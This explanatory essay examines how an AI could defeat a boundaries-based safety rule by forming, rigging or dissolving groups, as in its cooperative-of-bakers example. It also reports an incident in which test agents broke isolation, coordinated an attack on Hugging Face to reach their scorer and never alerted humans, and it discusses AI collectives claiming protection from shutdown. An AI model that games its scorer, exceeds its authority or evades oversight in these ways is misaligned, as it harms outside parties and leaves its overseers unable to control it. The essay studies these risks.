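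Even a good detector can wrongly flag many genuine accounts when most accounts are genuine. Suppose a platform has a million genuine accounts and 10,000 fakes, and its detector catches 90% of the fakes but also flags 1% of the genuine accounts. It flags 9,000 fakes and 10,000 genuine accounts, so a flagged account is more likely to be genuine than fake.

Such mistakes can spread from one platform to another. When the cryptocurrency project Hop Protocol gave away tokens, it invited the public to look for people claiming under several names, known as Sybils. Later projects copied its list of suspects and disqualified them too. *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops* (2022) criticises this because it is hard to be sure that an account is a Sybil without matching patterns of activity and transfers. A platform should therefore give people a chance to answer before it excludes them, and shouldn't treat another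 platform's suspicion as proof.

A genuine burst of activity can also look coordinated because the people involved did coordinate it. Workers planning a strike may all post on the same evening, with the same slogan and from new accounts that their employer can't trace.

Members of a real group may have good reasons to hide their names. In the 1950s Alabama demanded a list of the members of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. The Supreme Court refused to enforce the demand in 1958, because members whose names had become public had lost their jobs and faced threats of violence. A rule that recognised only groups with public membership lists would have either excluded the NAACP in Alabama or exposed its members to the people they most needed protection from.

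American labour law has a partial solution that is much older than personhood credentials. Workers who want a union election usually have to give the National Labor Relations Board signed cards from at least 30% of the workforce. The Board checks the cards but doesn't show them to the employer, and the workers then vote by secret ballot. This works only if workers can trust the Board to keep their names private.

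Naming a campaign's main sponsors is easier to justify than naming its members. The 20,000 people whose names appeared on the emails about gas appliances might reasonably want privacy, but whoever paid the consultant was using those names to try to influence a public decision. The board would have learned more about the campaign's independence from the sponsor's name than from every sender's address.

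## Could an AI change whose boundaries count by forming or breaking up groups?

An AI that can fake a group may also be able to organise a real one, or break one up by talking its members into leaving. That is a problem for a proposal in AI safety research to build AI systems that don't cross an agent's boundary without that agent's consent. If the rule covers groups, an AI that forms and breaks up groups can change whose consent it needs.

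### Safety as the preservation of boundaries

Utility theory describes an agent by its preferences. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, called boundaries a key concept missing from that theory, and later wrote of treating them "as more fundamental than preferences". *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, a post that quotes this remark, gives the example of a bacterium, which someone can protect by leaving its membrane intact, without knowing its preferences. The post suggests that much of what people mean by an agent's safety might be that its membrane stays intact.

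David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, adopted the idea in a safety plan with about £50 million of British government funding. In a reply to the post, he explained piercing a boundary in terms of a simplified model of a person, in which information arrives through the senses and the person decides what to do. An action pierces the boundary if it makes the model's predictions worse than they would have been without it. Enclosing someone's house in concrete while they are inside probably pierces their boundary, because in the model people can walk out of their homes. Ordinary speech doesn't pierce it, and neither does offering the person a bad deal that the AI knows they will accept.

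davidad attached several qualifications. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), he agreed that he mainly meant the boundaries of humans, with nations and institutions only a "maybe", and that protecting them would achieve a lot of what safety requires but not all of it. An AI would also need some positive goals, such as providing clean water, because destroying someone's food supply almost surely leaves their boundary intact. He called manipulation a weak point of the concept, and one of his suggested remedies was to forbid superhuman AI systems to communicate with people at all. He also didn't yet see how to work out the mathematics of consent, without which an overzealous protector might stop a surgeon from operating. Critch's index to the *«Boundaries» Sequence* notes that its posts differ in epistemic status, so readers can debate them separately.

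The loophole therefore affects a version of the rule that also protects groups. This version is a natural extension, since Critch's examples include companies and nations, but neither researcher has worked it out in detail. A commenter on the dialogue with davidad pointed out that people have to choose where a community's boundary lies, and that the laws and customs that define it vary from place to place. An AI could influence those choices.

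### Three ways to keep the rule and defeat it

Suppose nine bakers run separate stalls, and an AI working for a supermarket chain is trying to get their customer lists. To get all the lists, it needs consent from all nine bakers. The AI suggests that they form a cooperative to buy flour at a discount. The discount is real, and all nine join. Under the cooperative's rules, which the AI helped to draft, a majority decides what happens to the lists. The AI now needs only five votes to get all nine lists, and it has done nothing except talk to people and make them offers.

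The AI can also choose who joins which group. If ten of fifteen bakers would agree and five would refuse, it can invite them into five cooperatives of three, each with one refuser. Every cooperative then consents by two votes to one. An AI that chooses the voting procedure may not need a majority in favour, since some procedures let a group accept a pay cut that all its members reject.

Breaking up a group removes the party whose consent was needed. The cooperative's sourdough recipe is fairly safe while a majority has to approve its sale. If the AI persuades the bakers to dissolve the cooperative, or pays them to leave one at a time, each of them still knows the recipe. Unless they have promised one another to keep it secret, a buyer can get it from any baker willing to sell.

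The table gives the chance that the AI gets what it wants if each baker would agree with the same probability, whatever the others do:

| Chance that each baker agrees | Separate stalls: all nine must agree | Cooperative: at least five must agree | After a break-up: one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 0% | 0.1% | 61% |
| 40% | 0.03% | 27% | 99% |
| 70% | 4% | 90% | Almost 100% |

Merging the bakers into one group raises the AI's chance of getting the customer lists from 4% to 90% if each baker is 70% likely to agree. Breaking up the group raises its chance of getting the recipe from 0.1% to 61% if each baker is only 10% likely to sell. The differences are smaller if the bakers tend to think alike.

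An AI can also create new parties. It might set up a residents' association whose officers consent to a data centre that most residents have never heard of. It might also create groups whose boundaries nobody else may cross. If a thousand AI agents organised themselves well enough to count as a group agent, switching them off could violate that agent's boundary. The rule against violating boundaries would then protect the AI from the people the rule was meant to keep safe. Sybil attacks, which use fake identities, make such groups easier to create, but an AI can also create them with real members.

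The threat to the rule is hypothetical, because nobody has yet written the rule in a form an AI could follow. But there is evidence about two of the abilities an AI would need: organising a group and writing something its members will endorse.

### What 1,200 AI agents organised among themselves

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of cybersecurity skills. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an evaluation organisation, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and published the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

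The agents developed roles that nobody had assigned. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer, which became an important coordinator. While active, this successor sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to it. It also appointed recruiters, who looked for agents near the end of their budgets and pressed them to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks.

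The agents made rules too, using words such as HOLD, VETO, STOP and "owner" to manage what they shared. In one team, the agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding. A teammate looked up what the team had done in an earlier emergency, announced a countdown to allow time for a veto, and then replaced the file. Another agent asked for permission to email a stranger and dropped the idea after a veto. But an agent with a riskier proposal gave the others only about 40 seconds to object, and some agents ignored holds or overwrote one another's work.

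It's less clear that they had a collective purpose. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they wanted to find out how to pass anyway. METR used AI to classify the reasons 100 agents gave as they joined the attack at its busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the program that scored their work or access to it; 25 had an assignment from another agent or were dividing up the work; and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the collective. Most therefore had their own reason to join.

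Some agents still made sacrifices for the others. One agent had promised to risk its own task in an experiment and wrote, "We should obey collective." It then tried to delay, but apparently decided to go ahead after another agent pressed it to keep its promise. Some agents took their worries to the board instead of to a person. METR found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none tried to do so.

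Much of this effort rested on the agents' mistaken belief that the scorer would read their records to check for cheating. OpenAI had never set up that check. *Flag Game* (2026) describes how agents who had formed this belief from partial evidence spread it through the board. In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Simon (2026) distinguishes between coordinating well, believing what is true and staying within one's authority. The agents coordinated with some success, but they believed something false and exceeded their authority.

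METR's figures are rough. The records were far too long for the investigators to read, so they relied heavily on AI analysts, which they describe as often unreliable.

A later experiment suggests how easily such contact can begin. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, ran 70 agents at a time and gave half of them a task they couldn't finish without a key that another agent held. When a line in their settings listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 stuck agents posted requests for the key. When the line listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running. In another run, a rule forbade the agents to message one another, and 39 of 50 stuck agents posted anyway. But no agent that held a key opened the board, so nobody got help and no group formed.

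### Was it a group agent?

Press reports soon described the agents as a single actor. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) said they "built an organization", and Gizmodo called them a "hive mind". The newsletter Contraptions describes a dispute over whether this was an early machine civilisation or an ordinary security failure.

Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* argues that "1,200 agents" means one model run 1,200 times. It adds that talk of a machine mind hides people's decisions, such as switching off the safeguards and not monitoring the test. Cal Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* also warns against reading intentions into the models' reasoning text, which developers train them to produce before answering.

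These are good reasons to hold OpenAI responsible, but they don't show that the agents weren't a group. Copies of one model can still divide up work and follow rules. The fact that they are copies matters more when weighing their agreement, because endorsements from 1,200 copies may be little better evidence for a proposal than an endorsement from one.

Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, takes a position between the two, seeing the collective as "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation". Its projects outlasted the agents that started them, and agents treated its demands as reasons to act. But it had no stable membership and no single procedure for making decisions. Simon similarly finds that the population didn't "act as one", because the hierarchy was temporary and some agents refused to join or challenged their peers.

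Grinbaum's view seems right for the board as a whole. The agents could assign work and sometimes block it, but they had no way to combine 1,200 judgments into one. Some small teams came closer to being group agents, such as the one whose member checked precedent before replacing the file.

A causal test of group agency might not settle the question. If someone had told the agents that no scorer would read their records, the board would probably have changed direction, but so would 1,200 separate agents that all wanted to pass. A more informative test would be whether the agents avoided problems that a single well-organised agent wouldn't have, such as undoing its own work. METR found some cases in which they had such problems, but many in which they seemed to follow their own rules sensibly.

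Even if they were a group agent, it wouldn't follow that anyone should protect its boundary. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) separates legal agency from moral agency. A company can make contracts and answer for them in court whether or not it is a moral agent. The law could likewise treat a collective of AI agents as a party for some purposes without giving it a right not to be switched off.

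The case is direct evidence that AI agents can organise one another within hours without being asked, so a safety rule can't rely on a fixed list of groups. The case is much weaker evidence that an AI could organise people, who have other commitments and usually take longer to persuade. Agents' ability to organise one another isn't always harmful. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment, partly inspired by the incident, in which researchers set agents of the same kind to work on a useful problem.

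### Can an AI write a group's opinion?

Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator with more than 5,000 people in Britain, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of small groups each wrote down their opinion on a political question. A language model drafted statements for the group, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system put forward those with the widest predicted support. Members then criticised a draft, and the system revised it. Members preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The human mediators were other participants, so a skilled professional might have done better.

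A single statement can hide a minority's view. In *Generative Social Choice*, Sara Fish and colleagues therefore had a language model write several statements that represent a population's opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. In a study of how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 people felt that a set of five statements represented them mostly or perfectly. In 2025 Niclas Boehmer, Fish and Ariel Procaccia extended the method to cases where the model's answers are only approximately right.

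These systems are meant to help groups, but they also give whoever controls the drafting a good deal of power. Suppose six of the nine bakers would accept a statement that customer lists must stay private, and a slightly different six would accept one that allows their sale once a year. If the AI offers only one of these drafts, it decides the policy, and the minutes record a two-thirds majority either way. Tessler and colleagues' participants could criticise the drafts, which limits this power. Letting members propose their own drafts would limit it further. Without such safeguards, a vote for an AI's statement is weak evidence that the group formed the judgment itself.

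### What each repair would cost

The simplest fix is to protect only individuals, which is close to what davidad mainly had in mind. The cooperative's vote could then never replace a baker's consent, and creating a group would not add anyone whose consent counts. But people would lose protection for things they can only hold as a group. An AI could buy the recipe from one disloyal baker, or pay a union's members to leave until none were left, without crossing any protected boundary.

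Every group could decide most things by vote but be barred from overriding certain protections for individual members. These would probably cover medical records, people's homes and the ability to leave the group. This seems the most useful of the repairs, because it protects people even if they joined carelessly. However, someone has to write the list of protections, and an AI could still use a majority against a minority on anything left off it, such as wages or customer lists.

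A commenter on the membranes post goes further, proposing that each person should have meaningful influence over any preference about them that an AI adopts, because what a group "wants" depends on an arbitrary choice of how to combine its members' wishes. The discursive dilemma supports this worry, since the same opinions can produce opposite verdicts under different voting methods. But nearly every group decision affects somebody, so a strong version of the proposal would bring back the individual veto.

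Each member would have to consent to what the merged group may decide and how, as well as to the merger itself. All nine bakers agreed to form the cooperative, but agreeing to join a group that buys flour isn't consent to joining one that sells customer lists. The drawback of requiring everyone's consent is that a few people can block a useful merger. If 100 people are each independently 99% likely to agree, the chance that all of them do is 37%. The group could let those who refuse stay out, but that is hard to arrange for a town or a state. The requirement also doesn't help if the AI is good enough at persuasion, a weakness that davidad acknowledged.

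If groups that the AI itself made had no standing, a collective of AI agents couldn't use the rule to protect itself. But among people, it's hard to say who made a group. Tenants who asked a chatbot to draft their association's rules could lose the association's protection, and a landlord could discredit a real association by having an AI help it. A better test would be whether the members understand the rules and can change them without the AI's approval. Labour law has a similar test for whether an employer controls a union.

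None of these repairs does much about an AI breaking up groups. It might help to judge the AI by the boundaries that existed before it intervened. An AI that had helped dissolve the cooperative would then still need a majority of the former members to approve the sale of the recipe, and one that had helped form it would still need all nine bakers' consent to take their customer lists. This fits davidad's definition, which already compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise.

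But groups also change without an AI's influence, and bakers who would have closed their cooperative anyway shouldn't need one another's permission forever. As time passes, it becomes harder to tell which changes the AI caused. The old boundaries could expire after a few years, but an AI could still break up a group and wait for them to lapse.
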